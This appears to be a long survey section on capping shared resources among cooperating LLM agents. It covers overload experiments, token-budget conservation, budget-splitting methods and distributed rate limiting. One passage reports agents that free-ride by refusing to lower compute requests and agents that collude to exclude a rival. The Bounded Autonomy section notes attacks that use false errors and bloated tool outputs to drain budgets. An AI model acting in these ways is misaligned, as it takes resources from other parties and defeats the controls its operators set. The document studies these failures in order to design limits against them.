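| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
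| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

With a capacity of 1, 2 or 3, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With a capacity of 4 or more, levels 4 and 5 did best. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concluded that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should have varied models that learn.

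### What the simple baseline knows

No language model makes a decision at level 1. Johnson calculated its results for seven agents that each request access with probability C/7, where C is the capacity. With a capacity of 2, the number of requests then has these probabilities:

- No requests: (5/7)⁷ = 9.5 percent
- One request: 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ = 26.6 percent
- Two requests: 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ = 31.9 percent
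- Three or more: the remaining 32.1 percent

The best performer under scarcity therefore overloads the resource in about a third of all rounds and leaves some of it unused in more than a third. An enforced cap would prevent every overload, and the agents would use the whole resource whenever at least two of them requested it.

The baseline sets the probability at C/7, which also requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which Johnson told the other agents. The outside program used the capacity to calculate q, but this did not make the agents' average demand match the capacity. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the models agree on the forecast, the average probability of a request is then exactly 0.5, whatever the forecast is. Demand therefore starts at about 3.5 requests per round whether there is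 room for one agent or for six. Johnson reports that demand in the level 5 groups stayed around 3 to 4 even when there was room for more.

Seven fair coins would behave in much the same way. The table compares how often the coins and the baseline would overload the resource.

| Capacity | Baseline (probability C/7) | Fair coins (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
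| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Coin-flipping agents do worse than the baseline up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 upward, the same crossover that Johnson found. At a capacity of 1, Johnson's level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the coin-flipping agents' 94 percent. The crossover is therefore poor evidence about intelligence, since agents with no intelligence would also produce it.

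The differences among the more sophisticated levels are more informative because they show the effect of herding. When identical agents learn from the same results, all seven can end up making the same choice at once. The level 5 agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. If each group acts as a block, the variation in demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd. In a test with 15 agents, group formation reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 6 agents, but increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for 10.

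Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. At a capacity of 1, the followers in level 5 won 84.2 percent of their rounds. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, when only agents that held back could win. Followers must therefore have earned most of their points by staying away, without getting access to the resource.

### Whether more capable agents do worse

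Johnson's five levels add variety, learning and groups to small models, but none of them uses more capable models. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares smaller and larger models in groups of four agents sharing a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and groups of smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent. Four agents flipping fair coins would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

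Mori and Johnson told the agents both the capacity and the number of players, so ignorance does not explain this failure. The scoring rule does not explain it either. With three agents and room for one, the group wins the most points if each agent makes a request half the time, rather than a third of the time, the rate at which average demand equals capacity. This raises the overload rate from 26 to 50 percent. With four agents and room for two, however, both rates are one half, and agents choosing independently at that rate should have overloaded the resource in only 31 percent of rounds.

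The difference between larger and smaller models is much less certain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality alone had a large effect. When three larger models shared a resource with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 percent.

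Another figure is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent overload rate. Mori and Johnson grouped the agents by behaviour, and one cluster contained 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with larger models. On average, members of that cluster took part in an overload in only about 21 percent of rounds. But overloading two places takes at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds.

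Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and therefore make their requests at the same moments. This explanation does not fit their optimists well, because those agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. The agents asked too often, and three independent agents that each request access 80 percent of the time would overload a single place in 90 percent of rounds.

Excessive caution left some agents waiting a long time for the resource. About a quarter of the agents asked for it only 20 percent of the time, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. An overload alarm would not detect this starvation because these agents add little to demand.

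Comparing the same model with more and less reasoning is a cleaner test of ability. In the energy experiment, more reasoning helped Gemini greatly but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. In the harshest version of the fishery, more reasoning raised survival elevenfold, although most communities still failed. These results support the claim that an operator cannot count on greater ability to replace a limit, but not the stronger claim that smarter agents do worse.

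Giving agents more information about each other is no substitute for an enforced limit either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play El Farol and five other games for 20 rounds. Every agent saw a summary of the previous round, and the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices it could also see. In games where agents gained by agreeing or by sharing discoveries, the extra information tended to help or made no difference. In El Farol, it tended to reduce the group's welfare, because agents reacted to the same past choices and moved away from them together. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the group did best when agents saw only the summary.

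### The contest for server compute

In the energy experiment, a patient selfish agent had a reason to preserve the pool. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which an agent gains by taking too much. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops (trillion calculations per second). In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total was at most 20, each agent got its full request. If the total was higher, each got its request multiplied by (20/total)².

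Suppose all five agents request 4 teraflops, which uses the server fully. If the video agent then raises its request to 8, the total becomes 24 and the server multiplies every request by 0.69. The video agent now gets 5.6 teraflops and each of the others gets 2.8, so it gains 1.6 while the other four lose a total of 4.9. In any single round, an agent gets the most compute by requesting 8, whatever the others do. But if all five request 8, each gets only 2, half of what each gets when all request 4.

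Because the penalty is squared, half the server's capacity goes unused. If the server had just scaled the requests down to fit, five requests for 8 would have given each agent 4 and used all the capacity.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told each agent to put the quality of its own work first and avoiding the penalty second, the second reversed the order, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents also received a report of what they had been given and how much the server had cut. The second and third prompts reduced the losses, but none of the three ended them. Some agents refused to lower their requests and counted on others to do so, and no agent earned credit for asking for less. The reports had already shown the agents what their requests added up to, so this was free-riding. A hard limit of 4 per agent would have prevented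 the penalty in every round.

Agents can also work together to shut out a rival. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C queued for a graphics processor that cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Each started with $180 and earned $500 for finishing the first stage, so none could afford the second stage at the higher price. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

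A used this power in four of six trials, always choosing C. In one log, A gave its reason as "Creating an ally". When the move was free, A and C tended to promote each other until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished their jobs, while B could not afford even its first stage. When the move cost $80, their alliance was brief. A finished its job, but C completed only its first stage.

Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure. It was bad for B, but under the ordinary queue no agent would have finished its job. The three first stages would have taken 18 of the 20 cheap hours, leaving too little time for any second stage.

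## Agent Contracts and ZEBRA: dividing one budget among cooperating agents

When all the agents work for one principal, the principal's software can divide the shared budget before any of them starts. The shares must not add up to more than the principal agreed to pay, even when agents delegate work to other agents, and the money should go where it helps most. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) mainly covers how to stay within the total, and *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) covers how to choose the shares.

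### Passing a budget down a tree

Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. They call this rule conservation because delegation divides the existing budget without adding to it. For example, a coordinating agent that receives 100,000 tokens for a root task could keep 10,000 for its own planning and give 30,000 to each of three sub-agents, one of which could split 20,000 of its share between two helpers.

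The agent's own spending has to count too. If the coordinator gave away all 100,000 tokens and then used 10,000 on planning, the group could spend 110,000 while every sub-agent kept to its limit. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, therefore require

c + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ ≤ B

where B is the agent's budget, c is what it spends itself, and B₁ to Bₖ are the budgets of its sub-agents. They prove that the whole tree then stays within the budget at its root. An agent at the bottom of the tree spends at most its own budget. An agent one level up spends c plus, at most, the budgets of its sub-agents, and the rule keeps that sum within B. The same step works at every level up to the root. Retries do not break the bound, because they draw on the same budget.

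These budgets cover six quantities, including tokens, calls and passes through the agent's loop, and the rule has to hold for each of them. In one example, the coordinator has 500,000 tokens, 100 calls and 30 passes. Its researcher, coder and tester together receive 160,000 tokens and all 100 calls and 30 passes. The coordinator therefore can't make any calls itself, although it has more than two thirds of its tokens left.

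Talluri and colleagues check the planned tree before the first model call. Their proof assumes that every tool has a known, fixed cost. If costs vary, the proof guarantees only that average spending stays within the budget. The tree's arithmetic is sound, but total spending is sure to stay within the budget only if something else keeps each agent to its share.

The bookkeeping can also go wrong. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deducts a sub-agent's budget from its parent's so that they can't both spend the same tokens. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10,000 tokens could allocate −5,000 tokens to a sub-agent and end up with 15,000. The next version rejected negative amounts.

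A computer-checked proof can rule out some mistakes of this kind. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which parent agents lend budget to their sub-agents, and includes a proof that a tree of agents can never spend more than its root's budget. The proof covers a single batch of loans and does not yet extend to later loans or to budget that sub-agents give back.

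### Splits, reserves and returns

Ye and Tan set aside a reserve of 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs, and describe three ways to split the rest. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens, the reserve is 10,000, and the estimated difficulty of the work is 1 for agent A, 2 for agent B and 3 for agent C.

| Split | How it works | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Everyone gets the same | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
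| Proportional | Shares follow estimated difficulty | 15,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Negotiated | Agents make requests and a coordinator decides | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Agent Contracts recommends equal shares when nobody knows how difficult the work is. In a negotiated split, the coordinator caps requests so that agents cannot claim too much. The cap does not correct requests that are too low, which are likely because models underestimate their own token use.

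When an agent finishes, the unused part of its share joins the reserve. If A uses 12,000 of its 15,000 tokens and B uses 20,000 of its 30,000, the reserve grows from 10,000 to 23,000. The coordinator can then raise C's limit from 45,000 to as much as 68,000. This works best when agents run one after another. If all three run at once, C may reach its limit before the others finish and return their unused tokens.

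Returning money is safe only if the agent has really stopped spending it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a group makes three payments on a budget of two:

1. The coordinator may authorise two payments and assigns one each to A and B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the coordinator concludes that A has failed and takes back its unit.
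4. The coordinator gives the unit to B, which makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The allocations never added up to more than two, so the conservation rule held. Zhu and Wang point out that Agent Contracts has no provision for a lost reply. Their system treats it like a call interrupted by a crash, so the unit stays charged to A until the outcome is known. If no evidence arrives, the system writes the unit off, which may waste some of the budget but avoids spending it twice.

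A related error can occur when two branches of the tree meet. Suppose two agents ask the same reviewer to check their work, and each passes on a reference to the same 5,000 tokens. If the reviewer's software adds the two references, it counts 10,000 tokens when only 5,000 were issued. Zhu and Wang avoid this by recording where each unit of budget came from.

### What the tests of Agent Contracts measured

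Ye and Tan tested conservation on 50 research topics, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. One agent gathered material, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report. With contracts, the three agents shared 100,000 tokens, and the first agent could make at most six web searches. The comparison runs had no such limits.

The headline result was zero conservation violations in 50 trials, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the group's budget. The software enforces that rule when it hands out the allowances, so the result shows that the program works as designed. It doesn't show whether agents keep to their allowances.

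One agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it, because the software checks usage only between calls. This overshoot did not count as a violation because the allowances still added up correctly. But if the other two agents had used their combined allowance of 60,000 tokens, the group would have used 116,000.

The contracts also seemed to make report quality more consistent. Other language models scored the reports, and the variance in scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts. Most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduced the ratio to 1.4, and Ye and Tan put the probability of a real reduction at 88.5 percent.

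In the coding test, one agent wrote a program, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents worked on each of 70 problems twice, once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Average rounds used | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
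| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90 percent, but its token limit cannot have stopped any runs, because the variance that Ye and Tan report implies that no run with a contract used more than 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the other changes. The contract also halved the number of rounds, allowed at most six model calls, and repeatedly showed the agents how much they had used. Because these changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

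A few runs with very high token use also inflated the average for the group without a contract. The standard deviation in that group was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the mean, so the contract probably reduced token use in a typical run by much less than 90 percent. Preventing such extreme runs is still a good reason to have a limit.

The agents solved 37 of 70 problems with a contract and 42 without one. The drop of 7.1 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on so few problems could easily have missed a real drop. The contract still looks worthwhile for anyone who can tolerate some failures, because the agents used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem with it and about 58,000 without it.

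Neither test compared different ways of splitting a budget.

### Which split is best

The best split depends on how much each agent's work improves with more tokens. Suppose a group has 140,000 tokens, and the value of x tokens is √x for agent A, 2√x for B and 3√x for C. Each extra token helps an agent, but less than the one before.

An extra token adds v/(2√x) to the total value when it goes to an agent that has x tokens, where v is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. With equal shares, an extra token adds 0.0023 if it goes to A and 0.0069 if it goes to C, so moving tokens from A to C raises the total. The total is highest when an extra token adds the same amount for every agent. This happens when the shares are proportional to v², or 1:4:9, which gives A 10,000 tokens, B 40,000 and C 90,000. At those shares, an extra token adds 0.005 for any of the three.

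| Split | A | B | C | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46,667 | 46,667 | 46,667 | 1,296 |
| Proportional to 1 : 2 : 3 | 23,333 | 46,667 | 70,000 | 1,379 |
| Best | 10,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 | 1,400 |
| Best, but with A and C confused | 90,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The best split is worth 8 percent more than equal shares, but only 1.6 percent more than the simple proportional split. Rough estimates are therefore good enough if they rank the agents correctly. Confusing A with C makes the split worth 23 percent less than equal shares, so equal shares are better than a split based on badly wrong estimates.

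### How ZEBRA chooses the shares

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, of Tel Aviv University, automate this calculation for work that passes through a series of phases. Their main example is a group of agents that writes a program by planning it, breaking the plan into parts, implementing them and refining the result. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

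1. A language model acting as controller reads the task. For each phase, it estimates how many tokens are needed to reach about 50 percent of the phase's potential quality, and how many to reach about 90 percent. It also estimates the highest quality the phase can reach, a, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a curve, a(1 − e^(−bx)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off at a. The number b sets how fast it rises. The software converts tokens to dollars because the phases use models with different prices.
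3. The software then solves a knapsack problem, which means choosing amounts that fit within a limited budget and have the greatest total value. It sets a trial price and gives each phase money until another dollar would add less value than that price. If this uses too much money, it raises the price, and if money is left over, it lowers it. A phase gets nothing if even its first dollar is not worth the price.

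For instance, if a phase needs 1,000 tokens to reach 50 percent of its quality and 4,000 to reach 90 percent, no curve of this shape passes through both points. ZEBRA's compromise curve reaches 47 percent at 1,000 tokens and 92 percent at 4,000.

One version of ZEBRA adds the values of the phases. Another multiplies them, on the reasoning that one bad phase can spoil the whole program. In the second version, a phase with no budget still contributes a factor of 1 − a, so the software can skip a phase that matters little.

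### How well ZEBRA works

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested ZEBRA on 150 programming problems, with 15 runs per problem for each method and budget. They compared it with a controller that divided the money directly, without curves or a solver. The budget was either half or 80 percent of what the agents spent on average without a limit. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the score without a limit. The figures for equal shares are calculated from the differences Hamri and Talgam-Cohen report.

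| Method | Half the usual cost | 80% of the usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| ZEBRA, adding values | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| ZEBRA, multiplying values | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| Controller divides the money directly | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Equal shares | about 85% | about 87% |

On easy problems, ZEBRA and the direct controller did equally well at these budgets. ZEBRA's advantage came from medium and hard problems, where it gave 60 to 66 percent of a tight budget to refinement. The direct controller gave refinement about half the budget regardless of difficulty.

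Some of the gain came from spending more. With the larger budget, ZEBRA's two versions spent 19 and 37 percent more than the direct controller, which had assigned a lot of money to phases that couldn't use it. The direct controller left 30 percent of its allocation unspent, and ZEBRA left 20 percent. Ye and Tan propose returning unused money to later phases, but neither method did this. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tried redividing the budget partway through, which did not improve ZEBRA's results.

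The controller's call also cost about a third of the tighter budget, and the main results count this as a separate expense. When that cost was deducted from the budget, ZEBRA still led by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale at the 80 percent level. The problems cost only one or two cents each, and the controller's cost is roughly fixed, so it would matter much less for a task costing several dollars.

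An organisation that keeps records of past runs can get most of the benefit without a controller. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen measured what each phase spent without a limit, then divided later budgets in the same proportions, with 71 percent going to refinement. This method beat the direct controller by 2.5 points. It matched the version of ZEBRA that adds values and fell about one point short of the version that multiplies them. ZEBRA is therefore most useful for kinds of work with no spending history.

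Equal shares did much better on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. The agents answered each question directly, researched it, and then combined the results. With half the usual budget, equal thirds and the better version of ZEBRA both retained about 92 percent of the normal score, while the direct controller retained 83 percent. The controller had spent two thirds of the money on the direct answer and left 11 percent for combining the results. ZEBRA divided the money into shares of 31, 39 and 30 percent, close to equal thirds, without being instructed to.

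ZEBRA also tolerated inaccurate curves. Adding random errors of about 50 percent to the estimates lowered the score by 1.4 points, and ZEBRA still beat equal shares. Large errors in a similar direction lowered the score more and removed ZEBRA's advantage over the direct controller. All the main tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024, but ZEBRA kept its lead when newer models served as controllers.

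### When a model divides its own budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) tested more recent models on a similar problem. It gave one model six problems and a single budget, and let the model decide how much to spend on each problem. No other agents took part, so the test measures only how well a model divides a budget, a skill that a coordinating agent also needs.

Each set contained three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without labels. There were 50 sets each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The budget was 20 or 80 percent of what the model used when it had no limit. It was counted in tokens in the version of the test where the model could only write text, and in actions in the version where it could run programs.

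Wang and colleagues also had each model attempt every problem separately, 25 times in total across five budget levels. They used these runs to work out what an equal split would have achieved, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt had solved it using no more than a sixth of the shared budget.

When the models worked without tools and had the larger budget, the equal split beat the splits that several models chose themselves. The paper's summary puts the number at three of the six main models, but its results section lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

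The comparison also favours the equal split, because one lucky attempt earns a full point. At the larger budget, ten of the 25 attempts had limits low enough to qualify automatically. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 percent. The models' own scores were averages over five runs, so one lucky run could not earn a full point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real test with six equal limits might turn out differently.

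Stronger evidence of poor division is that the models in effect spent their budgets on a first-come, first-served basis. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels, although the order was random. With the smaller budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of a model's output, compared with an equal share of 16.7 percent.

Equal shares have their own weakness when the budget is very small. With the smaller budget, an equal share for GPT-5.5 was 38 tokens per mathematics problem, 47 per programming problem and 6 per abstract reasoning problem. Almost no problems can be solved with so few tokens, so it is better to divide the budget among only a few of them. ZEBRA's solver similarly gives some phases no tokens.

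Wang and colleagues then had three models with tools and the smaller budget try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. In programming, this rule raised the number of problems solved out of six from 2.60 to 4.10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2.02 to 2.92 for GLM-5.2, and from 1.00 to 1.56 for Hy-3. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it lowered the score in four of six cases. They suggest that a first attempt at a program gives useful feedback because the program either runs or fails, while a short attempt at a mathematics problem may reveal little about whether more effort would help.

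Letting a coordinating model divide a budget by intuition alone is therefore risky. The model's split did better than equal shares on Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's programming problems, but worse on their HotpotQA questions. Measurements of what each agent spends are a better basis, if available. Otherwise, equal shares are a reasonable starting point, as long as each share is large enough for an agent to finish something.

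### Tying the allowance to the task

Even a carefully chosen split doesn't limit total use if an agent can get another share by restarting. Suppose every new agent receives 20,000 tokens. If an agent gets stuck and the software replaces it four times, one piece of work has received 100,000 tokens, although no agent has exceeded its limit. This can happen without anyone cheating, because restarting a failed agent is a normal way to handle errors. An outsider can also trigger restarts by feeding the agent false error messages.

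*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving the allowance to the subtask. A trusted control program loads a fixed plan of subtasks before the agent starts, and the agent cannot add any. Each subtask receives its main allowance once. If the agent retries, restarts, changes its name or makes a new plan, it still draws on what is left of that allowance.

An allowance that never renews could leave interrupted work unfinished, so Chen and colleagues set aside part of the total budget for recovery. All subtasks share this reserve, nothing can refill it, and the whole run gets a fixed number of recovery attempts. For example, if a run with 1 million tokens reserves 10 percent, its recoveries can use at most 100,000 tokens in total.

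Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service and similar tasks, using two agents with the same plan. One had the budget controls and the other did not. Without an attack, they performed about equally well and used about the same number of tokens. The researchers then attacked them in three ways, with these results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity:

- **Very long tool outputs:** The controls reduced token use by 76.9 percent, from 912,800, and lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points.
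- **Repeated insertion of useless text:** Token use fell from 274,700 to 212,800, but the success rate also fell, from 57 to 43 percent.
- **False timeout errors:** Token use fell by only 5.1 percent, from 218,300 to 207,200, and the success rate rose from 43 to 48 percent.

These tests do not show how much the one-time allowance contributed, because the controlled agent had several other protections. The false timeouts came closest to testing it, since they encourage retries, and the saving there was small. No attack tried to gain a new allowance by renaming an agent. The recovery fund clearly helped, raising success rates across all intensities from 21 to 58 percent, from 23 to 64 percent and from 31 to 55 percent in the three attacks.

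Recovery also depends on saving what the agent has already done. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a task needing more than one budget period will never finish if every run starts from the beginning. The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for a final report that the next run can use. This reserve has to come out of the original limit, because giving the agent an extra turn after it reaches the limit would make the real limit higher than the stated one by an unknown amount.

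The software must also know which task an agent is working on without relying on the agent to report it. In the system that *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes, the control software issues a limited number of task identifiers and assigns one to each new agent. If a coordinator starts more agents than planned, the identifiers run out and the extra agents have no claim on the budget. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies the same principle to a token bucket that limits an agent's extra permissions. Sub-agents share their parent's bucket. Each repeated request takes more tokens from the bucket, and the count of earlier requests covers the agent's whole family, so starting a new sub-agent does not reset the count.

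If the allowance is tied to the root task, the only way to get more is to create another root task. *FactGate* (2026), a system that limits how much data agents can read, counts what an agent and all its descendants read against one limit. Two root tasks still have twice the capacity of one, as two Docker sessions do. FactGate therefore requires a person to approve every new task and sub-agent, which controls the total but prevents agents from delegating work on their own.

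## Distributed rate limiting: one limit enforced at many points

Large systems often admit requests at several gateways in different places, and checking a single distant counter delays every request. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) studies this problem for internet traffic.

Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a hosting company with ten sites that wants to hold one service to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in total. If every site allows the full 100 Mbps, the service can use 1,000 Mbps. If every site allows 10 Mbps, the total stays within the limit, but the service gets only 20 Mbps when all its users connect through two of the sites. The researchers wanted the ten sites to act like a single limiter, giving each connection the speed it would get if all the traffic passed through one point.

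### Three designs

Each site runs a limiter, a program that forwards data or discards it. To share one limit, the limiters need each other's traffic figures. If each one reported to all the others, 490 limiters would send 239,610 messages per round. Raghavan and colleagues used gossip instead. After each measuring interval, a limiter sends its latest figures to a few others chosen at random, which update their own estimates of the total. With three recipients each, 490 limiters send 1,470 messages per round. Updates still spread quickly, because more limiters can pass them on in every round. Torre, Chang and Wang, in *Distributed Rate Limiter*, a 2026 replication at Stanford, estimate that 1,000 limiters with two recipients each would need about ten rounds to spread an update, which would take about one second at ten rounds a second.

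Raghavan and colleagues compared three ways to use these figures.

In the **global token bucket** design, every limiter simulates one central token bucket. Each limiter's bucket refills at the full global rate and loses tokens for both local traffic and the traffic other sites report. If the other sites report 70 Mbps, a bucket that refills at 100 Mbps has 30 Mbps left for local traffic. The limiter keeps draining the bucket at the last reported rate until a new report arrives, even if that rate is outdated.

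**Global random drop** discards data at random instead of using a bucket. If the total demand D exceeds the limit L, every limiter discards each piece of data with probability (D − L)/D. On average, a share L/D gets through, so the total is L. When demand is 125 Mbps and the limit is 100 Mbps, each limiter discards about a fifth of what it receives.

**Flow proportional share** gives each site its own token bucket and keeps adjusting the local limits. Each site's share of the global limit is proportional to a weight, which approximates the number of active flows there that could use more capacity. A flow is the data sent over one connection. The limiter calculates the weight by dividing its local limit by the speed of its fastest flow.

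The aim is max-min fairness among all the flows, wherever they enter. Suppose two sites share 10 Mbps and start with local limits of 5 Mbps each. The first has three flows at 1.67 Mbps each, and the second has seven at 0.71 Mbps each. Dividing each local limit by the flow rate gives weights of 5/1.67 = 3 and 5/0.71 = 7, so the local limits become 3 and 7 Mbps, and every flow gets 1 Mbps. If something else holds a flow to half the speed of the fastest one, that flow adds only half a unit to the weight. If a site uses less than its local limit, the limiter sets a weight that lowers the limit to what the site is using.

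### Accuracy, responsiveness and communication

No limiter can react to a surge at another site until it receives an update from that site. Suppose two gateways share a limit of 10 calls a second under random drop, and demand at each jumps from 5 to 10 calls a second at the same moment. Each gateway adds its own 10 to the other's old 5, gets 15, and refuses a third of its calls. Together they admit 13.3 calls a second. Once the new figures arrive, both refuse half and the total returns to 10. If the updates take two seconds to arrive, the gateways admit about seven calls too many.

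More frequent messages shorten this delay but use more capacity. They also make the estimates more erratic, because brief bursts have a larger effect on measurements over short intervals. Averaging over several intervals smooths the bursts but makes the limiter slower to respond to real changes. Improving accuracy (how closely the total keeps to the limit), responsiveness or communication overhead therefore usually worsens one of the other two.

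The designs differ in how well they tolerate old information. Raghavan and colleagues first tested them with two limiters sharing a 10 Mbps limit, with three flows at one site and seven at the other. They then added flows one at a time across five limiters, and finally ran up to 490 limiters sharing a 50 Mbps limit.

| Design | Two sites with 3 and 7 flows | More limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Global token bucket | Total near 10 Mbps, but the larger site took almost all of it | Dropped from the later tests |
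| Global random drop | Close to the right split, with short bursts | Exceeded the limit with more than 50 limiters |
| Flow proportional share | Close to the right split, and steady | Kept to the limit with 490 |

Random drop needed new figures every 50 milliseconds. When they came every 500 milliseconds, it discarded data erratically because the amount of data in transit had changed by the time they arrived. Proportional share worked well at 500 milliseconds because the number of flows at a site changes much more slowly than the amount of data they send.

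The largest test sent 1,249 flows through 490 limiters, and gossiping each update to more than three other limiters brought little benefit. Each limiter sent 60 messages of 48 bytes every second, or about 23 kilobits per second. Together, these messages used 11.3 Mbps, about 23 percent of the 50 Mbps limit being enforced. Raghavan and colleagues reported a total of only 1.4 Mbps, less than 3 percent of the limit, because they confused bytes with bits.

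The gain over fixed shares was clearest in a test on ten web servers across North America with a joint limit of 5 Mbps. When all the demand moved to four of the servers, fixed shares of 0.5 Mbps per server could deliver at most 2 Mbps in total. Proportional share delivered the full 5 Mbps, though it occasionally exceeded the limit briefly.

Torre and colleagues repeated the two-site test with their own software. The global token bucket again starved the smaller site. Proportional share settled at 6.2 and 3.6 Mbps, reasonably close to the ideal 7 and 3. Random drop was harder to reproduce. The total peaked near 20 Mbps, twice the limit, and did not settle near 10 until they changed the rule. They smoothed the drop probability, began discarding data at 90 percent of the limit when demand was rising, and, above the limit, discarded 50 percent more than the formula called for. Even then the total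 stayed around 10.4 Mbps. They concluded that the original rule acts too late because the smoothing and the 40-millisecond round trip between the sites delay the estimate.

### Moving capacity between neighbours

Raghavan and colleagues proved that proportional share stays at the right division once it gets there, but left open whether it always gets there. *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues* (Stanojević and Shorten, 2008) describes a case in which it settles on a wrong division. Two sites have five flows each, but one flow at the second site has a much shorter round trip than the others and runs ten times as fast as the other four there. The first site's weight is 5. The second site's weight is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, because the limiter measures every flow against the fastest. The first site then gets 78 percent of the capacity, although both sites have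 five flows that could send faster.

Their alternative, C3P, needs no estimate of the total. Each limiter compares the share of data it discards with the shares at a few fixed neighbours, and capacity moves towards the site that discards more:

Cᵢ ← Cᵢ + η × (sum of pᵢ − pⱼ over the neighbours j)

Here Cᵢ is the limit at site i, pᵢ is the share that site discards, and η sets the size of each step. Each step raises one site's limit by the same amount that it lowers its neighbour's, so the total stays the same.

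For example, suppose gateways A and B may each admit 100 calls a minute, and agents send 200 a minute to A and 125 to B. A refuses 50 percent and B refuses 20 percent. If η is 50, the first adjustment moves 50 × 0.3 = 15 calls a minute from B's limit to A's. A then refuses 42.5 percent and B refuses 32 percent. The adjustments continue until both refuse 38.5 percent, with limits of about 123 for A and 77 for B.

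Stanojević and Shorten proved that the limits converge in this way if η is small enough. In their simulation of ten limiters that shared a 40 Mbps limit and exchanged figures only every two seconds, C3P averaged 39.98 Mbps, proportional share 38.66 and random drop 35.68. However, C3P was slow to adjust. Starting from equal limits, it took a couple of minutes to even out the refusals. A second algorithm, which equalised the speed of the fastest flows instead, took less than a minute. Many agent tasks would end before either algorithm finished adjusting.

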